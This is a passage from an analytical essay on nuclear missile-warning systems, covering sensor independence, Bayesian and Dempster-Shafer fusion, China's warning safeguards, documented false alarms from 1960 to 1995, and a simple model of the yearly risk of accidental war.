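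| How often a shared fault triggers both sensors | Probability of a threat after two alarms |
|---|---|
| Never | 50% |
| Once in 10 million cases | 47% |
| Once in a million | 33% |
| Once in 100,000 | 8% |
| Once in 10,000 | 1% |
| Once in 1,000 (every false alarm is shared) | 0.1% |

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It is easy to overlook when testing the sensors one at a time, because a fault that occurs once in 10,000 cases raises each sensor's false alarm rate only from 0.1% to 0.11%.

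Adding more sensors does not help if the same fault triggers them all. Their agreement has a likelihood ratio of at most 10,000, so even a hundred simultaneous alarms would leave the probability at about 1%. One more alarm from a sensor that the fault cannot affect would raise it to 91%.

### Infrared first, then radar

The United States seeks independent evidence of a launch through dual phenomenology, in which radar confirms an infrared launch report. Marsh's Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985), defines the term as using different types or families of sensors to detect the same launch. Sunlight on a cloud does not produce a missile's radar echo, and a spent rocket body in orbit has no burning motor for an infrared sensor to detect, so a natural event that triggers one sensor will rarely trigger the other.

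Both sensors can correctly detect a launch that is not an attack, such as a missile test. The radar track helps by giving a better estimate of where the missile will land.

War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes another pairing, of infrared sensors with sensors that detect nuclear explosions. Together they can show that an attack is nuclear, but only after a warhead has exploded, which is too late for launch on warning.

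Radar confirmation also takes time. In Marsh's model, the first satellite report takes two minutes, and the system takes another half minute to evaluate it. The second detection follows three to seven minutes later, and the NORAD commander then takes half a minute to assess the threat. These intervals give the following times for a 30-minute flight from a Soviet missile field and a 12-minute flight from a submarine.

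| Minutes left before impact | Intercontinental missile | Submarine-launched missile |
|---|---|---|
| After the first satellite report | 28 | 10 |
| After the second detection | 20.5 to 24.5 | 2.5 to 6.5 |
| After NORAD's assessment | 20 to 24 | 2 to 6 |
| For the President, if carrying out a launch order takes 3 minutes | 17 to 21 | 0 to 3 |
| For the President, if it takes 6 minutes | 14 to 18 | 0 |

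Waiting for radar is clearly worthwhile against an intercontinental missile. It takes a few minutes of a much longer decision period, and in the imaginary example it moves the probability from 0.1% to either 50% or 0.001%. Against a missile from a nearby submarine, the wait can use up all the time the President has to decide. A low trajectory lengthens the wait because the missile stays below the radar's horizon for longer.

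The model is only a rough guide to 1985 and a rougher one to the present. Marsh acknowledges that the stages overlap. Elsewhere in the thesis, she writes that radar picks up submarine-launched missiles two to five minutes after launch, which would leave the President several minutes instead of at most three.

In the procedure she describes, NORAD's commander reports either high or low confidence to the President, and reports high confidence if more than one kind of sensor confirms the warning. This label depends on how many kinds of sensor agree, so it should not be read as a probability. In the calculation above, the probability when two sensors agree could be 50% or 1%.

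Confirmation may also be unavailable in some places. Strategic Command's instruction SI 534-16 rates warning coverage by how much of a threat area the infrared and radar systems each cover. According to the extracts in Hayes, a system is rated green if it covers at least 75% of the area. A radar system rated green can therefore leave up to a quarter of the area uncovered, and the lack of a radar detection there would not be evidence either way.

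### Two satellites, one plume

Stereo coverage uses two infrared satellites to observe the same missile plume, mainly to fix its position. It is easy to confuse with dual phenomenology because both involve two sensors and one missile, but in stereo coverage both sensors detect the same kind of signal.

A second satellite provides some protection against false alarms. A glint depends on the angle between the Sun, the cloud and the satellite, so a satellite in a different position will often not record it. A faulty detector on one satellite also does not affect the other. But a large fire or explosion radiates heat in every direction, so both satellites would record it. An error in the ground software that interprets infrared signals would also affect the data from both.

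Repeated images from one satellite provide even less protection. The SBIRS constellation images the Earth every 10 seconds, according to CSIS, so a glint that lasts a minute would appear in six images.

### How independence is lost

Reports from different sensors may pass through the same computer or communications link. In 1980, the satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which covered submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to all four American command posts. The other radars sent theirs only to NORAD, which analysed the data and forwarded the results. Hart and Goldwater note that officers at the other three posts therefore had two separate computations for submarine-launched missiles, one from the direct data and one from NORAD. For intercontinental missiles, radar confirmation reached them only through NORAD.

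The chip that failed in June 1980 was in the equipment that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages, downstream of every sensor. A fault there can produce what looks like a report from any of them. The direct feed can reveal such a fault, but not a false detection by the satellite itself, because both computations start from the same satellite data.

Regional and strategic warning share an infrared satellite system, and Hayes points out that bad data or a cyberattack in that system could affect both at once. If a regional unit and the strategic warning centre both report a launch, their agreement may therefore add little evidence that the launch is real.

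Sensors with separate hardware can still make the same errors if their classifiers are trained on the same data. Because engineers have no recordings of a large nuclear attack, they might train an infrared classifier and a radar classifier on data from one simulation. If that simulation gets the attacker's decoys wrong, both classifiers may misjudge the real decoys. In Flynn and colleagues' radar experiment, a milder case of this problem, 25 networks trained on the same simulated images were less accurate together than a single network.

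The American system sends the same event data over more than one communications path to make delivery more likely, and software at the receiving end removes the duplicates. If the software missed a duplicate, one detection could look like two.

Rewording makes duplicate reports harder to recognise. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a hypothetical case in which a military exercise includes a fictional missile strike. One AI assistant summarises the strike, another turns the summary into a briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and proposes an urgent response. The exercise label is lost along the way, so an officer receives three consistent documents about an event that never happened. The article recommends keeping a record of each claim's origin attached through every summary and export.

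If an analyst treated three copies of one alarm as independent, they would calculate the odds of a threat as 0.000001 × 990³, or about 970 to 1 in favour, which is a probability of 99.9%. The correct probability is still 0.1%, because the copies add no information.

Fusion software can hide the same problem by merging data from several sensors into one score. Marsh describes an early system that automatically tried to combine reports from several satellites into a single message. A merged score of 50% could come from two sensors with likelihood ratios of 990 each, or from a single infrared reading with a ratio of 980,100 while the radar was out of order. The second case is much less trustworthy, because such an extreme ratio depends on assumptions about very rare clutter.

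In a fictional scene in War on the Rocks, an operator has less than two minutes to evaluate and report a warning. New machine learning tools have made the raw data inaccessible to him, and he cannot tell whether the system has malfunctioned or been hacked.

Fusion software that combines the full measurements usually makes better use of the evidence than a rule that counts yes-or-no alarms. It can calculate a merged score and still keep each sensor's likelihood ratio, so that someone can check where the score came from.

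### When the sensors disagree

Bayesian fusion handles disagreement in the same way as agreement, by multiplying likelihood ratios. In the imaginary example, an infrared alarm followed by radar silence gives a probability of a real threat of about one in 100,000. But that figure assumes the radar misses only 1% of real threats. If an attacker could jam or destroy the radar in half of all attacks, silence would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.5, and the probability would be about one in 2,000. So the method needs a reasonable estimate of how the radar performs during an attack, which nobody has measured.

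Evidential reasoning builds on Dempster-Shafer theory, which allows some belief to remain uncommitted. For each sensor, the software divides a total of 1, called mass, among sets of possibilities. If the radar data are inconclusive, the software assigns some of the mass to "missile or harmless" without splitting it between the two.

Dempster's rule multiplies the masses from two sensors and assigns each product to whatever the two sets have in common. Some pairs, such as "missile" and "harmless", have nothing in common, and their products add up to the conflict, K. The rule discards K and rescales the rest. In the notation of *Target Type Tracking with PCR5 and Dempster's rules*, slightly simplified,

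combined mass of X = m₁₂(X) / (1 − K)

where m₁₂(X) is the sum of the products assigned to X. In the invented example below, K is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

| | Infrared | Radar | Dempster's rule | Smets's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | 0.9 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Harmless | 0 | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Missile or harmless | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |

The result of Dempster's rule shows that a missile is the favoured explanation at 0.64, but not that the sensors sharply disagreed. Philippe Smets's alternative rule moves the conflict to an "unknown" category. In *A Target Classification Decision Aid*, Mansell (2013) describes Horizon, prototype software that helps a submarine's sonar team classify vessels, and thinks this more cautious rule may suit military use. A high value for "unknown" can mean that the evidence conflicts, that the target is missing from the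 database or that it is disguising its signature. In missile warning, any of these would be a good reason for a closer look.

The 0.64 also doesn't account for the base rate. If the software adds a base rate of one in a million as a third source of evidence, Dempster's rule gives a probability of only two in a million. A paper in the *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Neutrosophy* explains that when the inputs are ordinary probabilities, Dempster's rule gives the same answer as Bayesian fusion with equal prior probabilities for every possibility. With two possibilities, that means assuming a 50% chance of attack before any sensor has reported.

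A commander should not read a Dempster-Shafer result as a probability. In *A case of combination of evidence in the Dempster-Shafer theory*, Brodzik and Enders (2011) examine a case of conflicting evidence in which the combined masses differ from the probabilities given by the standard rules. They conclude that a probabilistic reading is not appropriate in general.

Severe conflict between sensors can also produce strange answers. Suppose that one sensor assigns 0.99 to "missile" and 0.01 to "glint", while another assigns 0.99 to "aircraft" and 0.01 to "glint". Under Dempster's rule, the combined result is that the object is certainly a glint, even though both sensors rated that very unlikely, because at least one sensor assigned zero to every other possibility. Bayesian fusion with equal priors gives the same result. The mistake is assigning zero to possibilities that could be true.

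Mansell's remedy is discounting, which moves part of each source's mass to "any of these". Horizon discounts a source by 0%, 20% or 40%, depending on whether the user rates it as certain, probable or possible. In the example, a 20% discount gives 0.44 each to "missile" and "aircraft", 0.01 to "glint" and 0.11 to "any of these", which is far more sensible. But Mansell also suggests that operators could repeat the calculation without discounting if the result is inconclusive. This is risky because it lets an operator who wants a clear answer get one by removing the allowance for error.

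Conflict is also useful as a sign that something is wrong. *An Application of Non-Monotonic Probabilistic Reasoning to Air Force Threat Correlation* (Laskey and Cohen, 2013) describes prototype software for pilots that assesses whether two reports of an anti-aircraft site refer to one site that has stayed put, one site that has moved or two different sites. In the paper's example, the reported positions were far apart, the site could move only a short distance, and earlier intelligence suggested that there was no other site. The conflict was about 0.41, well above the set limit of 0.25, so the software checked for electronic jamming. Based on the result, it discounted the second report by 40%, which brought the conflict just below the limit.

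Missile warning has a similar problem. Marsh notes that if a satellite and a radar place one launch in different locations, the system may display two launches, and that debris can sometimes make four or five missiles look like 30. The software therefore has to determine whether two reports concern the same object before combining them. Looking for the cause of a disagreement is sensible, but Laskey and Cohen's software selects checks by how much conflict they could remove per unit of cost. In missile warning, that could favour checks that lead the software to discount the one sensor that is right.

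Bayesian fusion seems the better basis for strategic warning because the base rate matters so much. It can also include sensor faults and jamming as explicit possibilities. Mansell chose evidential reasoning because it deals naturally with reports at different levels of detail, such as "submarine" and "Oberon class", but he did not reject probability theory as inadequate. A warning system could still display a measure of conflict beside a Bayesian probability.

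### China's safeguards

The US Department of Defense assessed in 2025 that China uses both infrared satellites and large radars to detect incoming intercontinental missiles, which would allow a counterstrike before the first warhead explodes. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) argues that China probably lacks a dual-phenomenology safeguard, which would require two distinct sensor types to confirm an attack before nuclear retaliation.

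Part of their evidence concerns speed. A 2020 Chinese military textbook stresses rapid response and barely mentions false alarms. More recently, an official at a research academy of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers worried mainly about false negatives.

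Researchers linked to the Chinese military have published data fusion methods that combine measurements from several sensors into one verdict on whether an object is a ballistic missile. Several Chinese analysts expect AI to help distinguish real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time. Richter and Tom infer that China may prefer such technical solutions to rules that would slow its response. They warn that operators under time pressure might rely on a high-confidence merged verdict instead of waiting for two separate assessments.

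There is good evidence of Chinese interest in fusion, but that interest is only weak evidence that the safeguard is missing. Chinese engineers would probably publish papers on fusion whether or not the safeguard existed, so the likelihood ratio of those papers is close to 1. The United States, for example, has dual phenomenology and still develops fusion software. The removal of security measures may be stronger evidence, but those measures could have concerned something other than sensor confirmation. The lack of public discussion is hard to interpret because a government might well keep such a rule secret.

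Some evidence suggests that China is cautious about automating retaliation. In 2021, an expert writing in the military's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as reasons against it, and in 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should remain in control of nuclear decisions. Richter and Tom consider automated retaliation unlikely. But a human who receives only a merged score can't check whether two sensors agree, so human control does not replace independent confirmation.

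Richter and Tom, students at the University of California, Berkeley, acknowledge that a confident assessment is difficult. They would find the safeguard's existence more credible if fused results were only advisory, if separate algorithms assessed each type of sensor, or if Chinese leaders said more about false alarms. They found few of these signs in Chinese publications. Their conclusion is plausible, but the public evidence does not establish what Chinese operators must confirm before they report an attack.

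## False alarms in missile warning and their consequences

Independent sensors exposed most of the false missile alarms that the public knows about. The errors arose at different points between the sensor and the commander. In some cases, software mistook a harmless signal for a missile. In others, the sensors correctly detected a rocket, but officers could not immediately rule out an attack. In November 1979 and June 1980, American displays showed hundreds of missiles that no sensor had detected. The American cases are much better documented than the Soviet and Russian ones because the US government has released many of its officials' memos from the time.

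### Harmless signals mistaken for missiles

On 5 October 1960, a new US warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon, and the system identified them as a potential missile threat. The likely reason is an ambiguity that affects any radar that sends pulses. An echo from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return. If a radar sends a pulse every 40 thousandths of a second and assumes that each echo belongs to the latest pulse, it cannot tell apart distances that differ by a multiple of 6,000 kilometres. An object 387,000 kilometres away then appears to be 3,000 kilometres away. (These are round numbers for illustration, not the Thule radar's settings.)

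Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, wrote that the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty. This figure is doubtful. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, mentions a report of an attack that officers quickly recognised as false, but gives no percentage. The system had not predicted any impact points, which is hard to reconcile with near-certainty about a massive attack. Both NORAD and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and intercontinental missiles, treated the alarm as false. If a display did show 99.9%, it probably meant that the echoes fitted a missile track better than anything else the software could recognise, and the software could not recognise the Moon.

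At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre put Colonel William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, on a threat assessment conference about an alarm from the Mount Hebo radar in Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told Brzezinski that one of three West Coast radars had indicated "with high confidence" a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. The duty officers considered bringing in Brzezinski, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

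Odom found it chilling to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system and to "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". But NORAD may have meant that the radar was working properly, not that an attack was probable. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) shows that NORAD reported its confidence in the system separately from its assessment of the threat.

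The cause is less certain than the official explanation suggests. In their 1980 report for the Senate, Hart and Goldwater attributed the alarm to a rocket body falling out of orbit. But two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation had made a falling object look less probable, and that the software should have been able to tell such objects from missiles. He thought the cause might never be known. The senators may have relied on a longer investigation, but they do not cite one. Their explanation is at least plausible, since another American radar had reported a falling space object with "high confidence" a few weeks earlier.

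The best-known false alarm happened shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at Serpukhov-15, the bunker that monitored the Soviet Oko warning satellites, when the system reported five American intercontinental missiles. *5 Cold War Close Calls* attributes the alarm to sunlight glinting off clouds near Montana. The Oko satellites viewed the missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rocket plume would stand out against dark space. Near the autumn equinox, the Sun, the clouds and a satellite lined up so that sunlight reflected into the sensor. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes the system as newly inaugurated, so its designers had little experience of such glints.

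Petrov later recalled that the system gave the alarm its highest reliability rating. He reported a false alarm anyway, because he thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles and he did not fully trust the new system. Soviet radars later detected nothing. The five reports confirmed one another less than they seemed to, because they came from the same kind of sensor under the same lighting.

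Yury Votintsev, the general who commanded the Soviet missile warning and missile defence forces, also described the false alarm in the 1990s. But the account of what Petrov thought and felt in the bunker comes from Petrov's own interviews. The claim that he prevented a nuclear war depends on a guess that his superiors would have believed a report of five missiles and acted on it without waiting for the radars. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations argued that no launch decision could have been based on a single source. The mission had an obvious interest in saying so, but a requirement for radar confirmation would have been sensible. Petrov probably removed one opportunity for a disastrous mistake, but it is impossible to say how many other safeguards remained.

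### Real rockets that looked like an attack

On 14 March 1980, during Soviet training launches near the Kuril Islands, the estimated landing area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), the US Strategic Air Command changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m. Washington time. Two minutes later the threat assessment conference began, and the aircraft from which the President could command a nuclear war started to roll. The conference ended after five minutes, once officers determined that the missiles had come down on the Soviet Union's Kamchatka Peninsula.

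Odom thought the duty officers might have avoided the conference, but that calling it was prudent. It is hard to fault them, because they had to decide before there was any information on the landing point, which settled the question.

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. A Russian warning radar detected it. The rocket had several stages, like a submarine-launched missile, and Russian planners worried that a surprise attack might begin with a single missile exploding high above the country to blind its radars. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew.

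The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, the radar track showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. How seriously the Kremlin took the alarm is disputed. Most of the evidence comes from later statements by Russian officials, and Yeltsin had political reasons to show that he was in control.

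### Test data on live displays

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet missile attack. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) relays Brown's explanation to the White House that a simulated attack had entered the live warning system. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. A National Security Archive headline gives 1,400 ballistic missiles, which may refer to all types or to a later moment.

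Within about a minute, officers at all three posts noticed that the displays did not match the sensors. The satellites had detected no launches and the radars no missiles, though both systems were working. Brown wrote that the officers conclusively judged the attack spurious in less than six minutes. By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the presidential command aircraft had taken off without the President.

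Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces reacted. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown told President Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody had ordered any nuclear forces to a higher alert. Brown's account deserves more weight because he had access to the records and was writing within two weeks of the event, although he had reason to reassure the President.

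It is also unclear how long NORAD believed the attack was real. According to the Archive's headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". That is hard to reconcile with what NORAD officers told Senator Hart a month later, which was that almost from the start they had seen a very high probability that the warning was false. However, the briefing was also an opportunity for them to present the command in a good light.

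Press reports blamed the false alarm on a staff member who had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. Software for testing NORAD's computers was "inexplicably transferred" to the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that the precise failure could not be reproduced. In March 1980 the next commander still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds.

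Brown assured Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible. Less than four months later, simulated data entered the system as real data on two consecutive days. On 5 March 1980, a computer at a radar site that was not yet in operation matched a simulated target to a real one. On 6 March, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position after receiving an incorrect instruction from Colorado. The Joint Chiefs of Staff noted that everyone involved in the second test had received 72 hours' notice and was connected by voice. These precautions did not prevent the error, but they made it much less dangerous because the participants recognised it immediately. No forces reacted on either day.

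### A fault in the outgoing messages

The alarms of June 1980 came from the equipment that carried NORAD's results to other command posts. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would be. A faulty chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. On 28 May this caused a six-second false display. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, describes the much longer alarm of 3 June.

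| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows two missiles, then quickly 200 |
| Less than 2 | SAC orders its crews to move to their aircraft and start engines |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display begins to show 200 missiles |
| Shortly after 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which have supposedly already landed |
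| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

The reported missile counts followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and they differed between command posts. No satellite or radar had detected a missile. The Pentagon's officers could also reject the report of 220 landed missiles because there had been no explosions. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. NORAD's staff, however, could not see what their computers were sending to everyone else, because their own display received its data by another route and never showed the false missiles.

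Voice reports added to the confusion. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), records that the US Atlantic command incorrectly reported signs of submarine-launched missiles during the incident.

After the first alarm, NORAD installed software to catch the error and returned its computers to their 3 June configuration to reproduce the fault. NORAD reproduced it on 6 June, but the new software failed to stop the false messages. SAC's crews started their engines again, and their alert lasted 17 minutes. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) notes that the presidential command aircraft did not move this time.

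Press reports attributed the alarms to a 46-cent chip. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again in tests. It was still the most likely cause, since engineers had found that its failure could explain the random 2s. But a single faulty chip could cause false alarms only because the system was not designed to check its outgoing messages against the data that went into them.

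### What a better classifier could have changed

| Alarm | Where the error arose | Would a better classifier have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Moon echoes looked like a missile threat | Yes |
| Mount Hebo, 1979 | Probably a falling rocket body looked like a missile | Probably |
| November 1979 | Simulated data reached live displays | No |
| Kuril Islands, March 1980 | A real missile had an uncertain landing point | Only by estimating the path better |
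| June 1980 | A chip altered outgoing messages | No |
| Oko satellites, 1983 | Sunlight looked like rocket plumes | Probably, if it had learned from similar glints |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | A research rocket resembled a missile | Perhaps |

A better classifier might have made the November 1979 false alarm worse. The test data imitated a Soviet attack, so software good at recognising attacks would have given the data a high score. The problem would be greatest for a classifier trained on simulated attacks, because the test data could closely match its training examples. The officers needed a record of where the data had come from.

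The June 1980 error arose after detection and classification, in equipment that changed correct zeros into 2s. A perfect classifier would not have prevented it.

The 1983 alarm is a more promising case for machine learning. A classifier trained on many sun glints would probably have recognised these. But training it would have required recordings from the same angles and season, and because the Oko system was new, its engineers could easily have had none before the first false alarm. In 1995, a classifier could have identified a large rocket with several stages without establishing whether it was part of an attack. The launch notice would have been more useful than any improvement to the radar's software.

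In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, judged that the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 had been preventable. But it expected that a radar could again falsely indicate a launch, because no system can cover every exception.

### From started engines to lost trust

An American alarm usually first sent bomber crews running to their aircraft to start the engines. SAC's rules in 1980 required this on any indication of an attack, even an ambiguous one. Hart and Goldwater defended the rule because the bombers might not escape if their crews waited for certainty. The step was also easy to reverse, and on both days in June the crews shut the engines down without taxiing.

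During the false alarm of November 1979, the presidential command aircraft took off. On 3 June 1980 it only taxied into position, but the US Pacific command launched its own airborne command post. The launch followed automatically from the threat assessment conference, which the duty officer had called mainly to end the incident by making sure that everyone knew there was no threat. Officers had already established that the warning was false, but the aircraft took off and stayed in the air for several hours, which made the American response more visible.

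An adversary might see such movements and raise its own readiness in response. American officers could then take that response as confirming the original alarm, although their own error had caused it. In 1980 journalists asked the Pentagon whether a false alarm could start such a chain reaction. An unnamed official would not rule it out and said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

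There is no evidence that Soviet forces reacted to the alarm of November 1979, and it is unclear whether Soviet intelligence detected it before the newspapers reported it. But Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, asked in a memo (State Department, 1979) whether Washington would not also be concerned if a Soviet false alert sent a dozen planes into the air. American diplomats briefed their NATO allies because they feared that Moscow would use the incident to cast doubt on American control of nuclear weapons while the alliance was debating new deployments in Europe.

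A false alarm also uses up minutes that leaders would need in a real attack. After the Mount Hebo alarm, Odom told Brzezinski that the White House could have connected him and the President instantly, but that they would have had only uncertain data. Hart and Goldwater noticed that an "air of confusion" persisted after the officers had recognised the June data as wrong, and asked whether the same crews could have handled a real attack that followed stray data.

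False alarms may also make people trust later warnings less. Brown told Carter that he was determined to prevent repeated false alarms from leading people to ignore a real one. Some loss of trust is reasonable, but only in the part of the system that failed. The June alarms were evidence that NORAD's outgoing messages were unreliable, but almost no evidence against the satellites, whose direct reports had been correct throughout.

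### Launch on warning

A government can reverse all of these responses until it launches its missiles. Crews can shut down engines, land aircraft, and turn back bombers that have left for their targets. But nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight. The country under attack would soon detect it with satellites and then with radar, and would retaliate in response to a correct warning, even though a false alarm had caused the first launch.

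The ability to strike as soon as warning arrived was an enduring priority for American war planners (National Security Archive, 2019). The first integrated American nuclear war plan, which President Eisenhower approved in late 1960, included both pre-emptive and retaliatory strikes. At that time, radars could give about 15 minutes' warning of an intercontinental missile attack. Infrared satellites later increased this to between 25 and 30 minutes. The extra time helped leaders check an alarm, but also made it more practical to launch before the first warhead landed.

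The argument for launch on warning is that missiles in silos cannot move. If an attacker could expect to destroy them on the ground, a first strike might look more attractive, and a government that waited would lose many of its weapons. A government with enough missile submarines has less reason to launch on warning because it can wait for proof of an attack.

How long a government can wait depends on where the missiles come from. Marsh's rough 1985 model left the President 14 to 21 minutes to decide about an intercontinental attack and at most three to decide about one from a nearby submarine. The false alarms show whether such periods are long enough to discover an error:

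- In November 1979, officers reached a firm judgment in less than six minutes.
- In March 1980, it took five minutes to establish where the Soviet missiles had landed.
- In June 1980, officers suspected an error from the beginning, but closing the conference took 32 minutes, which is longer than an intercontinental missile's flight.

A check that takes five or six minutes can easily be completed in the time available during an attack by intercontinental missiles, but not if a leader has only three minutes to decide. The displays of November 1979 and June 1980 both included submarine-launched missiles, so a leader who believed them might have felt pressure to decide before the check was complete.

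The National Security Archive also cites a 1996 account by Robert Gates, later Defense Secretary, in which Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. on 9 November 1979 to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski believed that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom told him that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates was repeating Brzezinski's account, and some details may be wrong. The hour and the rising numbers better fit the alarm of 3 June 1980, which began at 2:26 a.m. and produced displays of 200 and then 2,020 missiles. Whatever the date, the story suggests that an adviser was prepared to recommend retaliation before he knew what every sensor had detected.

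In the 1980s, the Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders before they could respond. If the system detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missile silos. Bruce Blair, an American researcher on nuclear command, was uneasy that it combined so much automation with so few people. But leaders who could rely on Perimeter to retaliate after an attack had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning.

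### How close the alarms came to war

Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" was the United States close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly judged the erroneous data and prevented any irrevocable reaction. Brown had reached a similar conclusion about November 1979, finding it reassuring overall that the system had corrected the error before it could spread dangerously. After the June alarms, he told Carter that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data, according to a memo that Time quotes.

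Brown also wrote that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computer system and that he considered the situation "very serious". This was compatible with his "no chance" statement, since he distrusted the computers but trusted the people who checked them. Still, "no chance" was much stronger than the evidence allowed. Four threat assessment conferences had ended well, but even if each had carried a 50% chance of disaster, all four would have ended well about 6% of the time.

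GAO wrote that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". This is a weaker claim than saying they nearly caused a war, and GAO's account of the individual alarms describes no such crisis. Brezhnev's complaint was serious, but both governments handled it as a diplomatic dispute.

Later critics argue that luck had more to do with the outcomes than officials admitted. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, pointed out that officers might have reacted more strongly if a Soviet missile test had coincided with a false alarm or if political tension had been higher. He also criticised officials for blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape instead of the system's design. Shulman had written in 1979 that such alerts were not rare and that the "complacency" about them disturbed him. Blair argued that safeguards had weakened once planners made launching under attack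 a standard option in the late 1970s.

In the false alarms of November 1979, June 1980 and 1983, officers had evidence that conflicted with the alarm, such as sensors that detected nothing or an implausibly small attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* credits low tension with making officers sceptical in 1979, but that can't be the whole explanation. By June 1980 the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and relations were much worse, yet officers again recognised the error quickly. Petrov did the same in 1983, another very tense year.

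The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 probably did not come close to causing a nuclear launch, because no one convened the conference that would have brought in the President, and sensors that were working normally contradicted the false data. A false alarm would be more dangerous if the United States and the Soviet Union were already expecting war and the second sensor used to check the warning was out of action or happened to detect a real missile test at the same moment. None of the well-documented cases combined these conditions. However, false warnings did occur during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, some of them involving NORAD, and the public knew almost nothing about them for many years.

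### Estimating the risk of accidental war

A simple model of this risk multiplies three quantities:

yearly probability of accidental war ≈ A × s × q

where A is the number of serious false alarms a year, s is the share of the time that the countries spend in an acute crisis, and q is the probability that leaders launch in response to a serious false alarm during such a crisis. The model ignores launches outside a crisis.

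The four threat assessment conferences in 18 months amount to about 2.7 serious false alarms a year. One of the four involved real missiles, but it counts here because there was no attack. This rate is consistent with Odom's 1979 statement that the White House received calls at the lowest warning level two or three times a year. If acute crises take up 2% of the time, or about a week a year, a serious false alarm would fall within a crisis about once in 19 years.

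| Probability of launch on a false alarm in a crisis (q) | Yearly probability of accidental war | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | About 19,000 years |
| 1% | 0.05% | About 1,900 years |
| 10% | 0.5% | About 190 years |

These results are based only on American false alarms at the 1979–1980 rate, which may have been unusually high because NORAD was installing and testing a new computer system. Including Soviet or Russian alarms would raise the estimated risk. The estimate would also rise if false alarms tend to cluster in crises, when more missiles and aircraft are moving and operators are more likely to interpret an ambiguous signal as an attack.

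The largest uncertainty is q, and the historical record does little to narrow it. If the same alarm rate and crisis share had held for 65 years, only three or four serious false alarms would have occurred during crises. The absence of a launch is statistically compatible with any value of q from zero to more than 50%. The record is therefore consistent with both Brown's "no chance" and the view that the world has been lucky.

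The model is more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting war. Halving the number of serious false alarms halves the yearly probability of war for any value of q, as long as leaders do not respond by trusting the remaining alarms more.

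## How operators respond to imperfect alarms

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to ignore a correct alarm, or respond to it late, after many false ones. When false alarms become rarer, people tend to trust the remaining alarms more, which is dangerous if one of them is false. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without adequately checking it against other evidence.

### Following a wrong alarm

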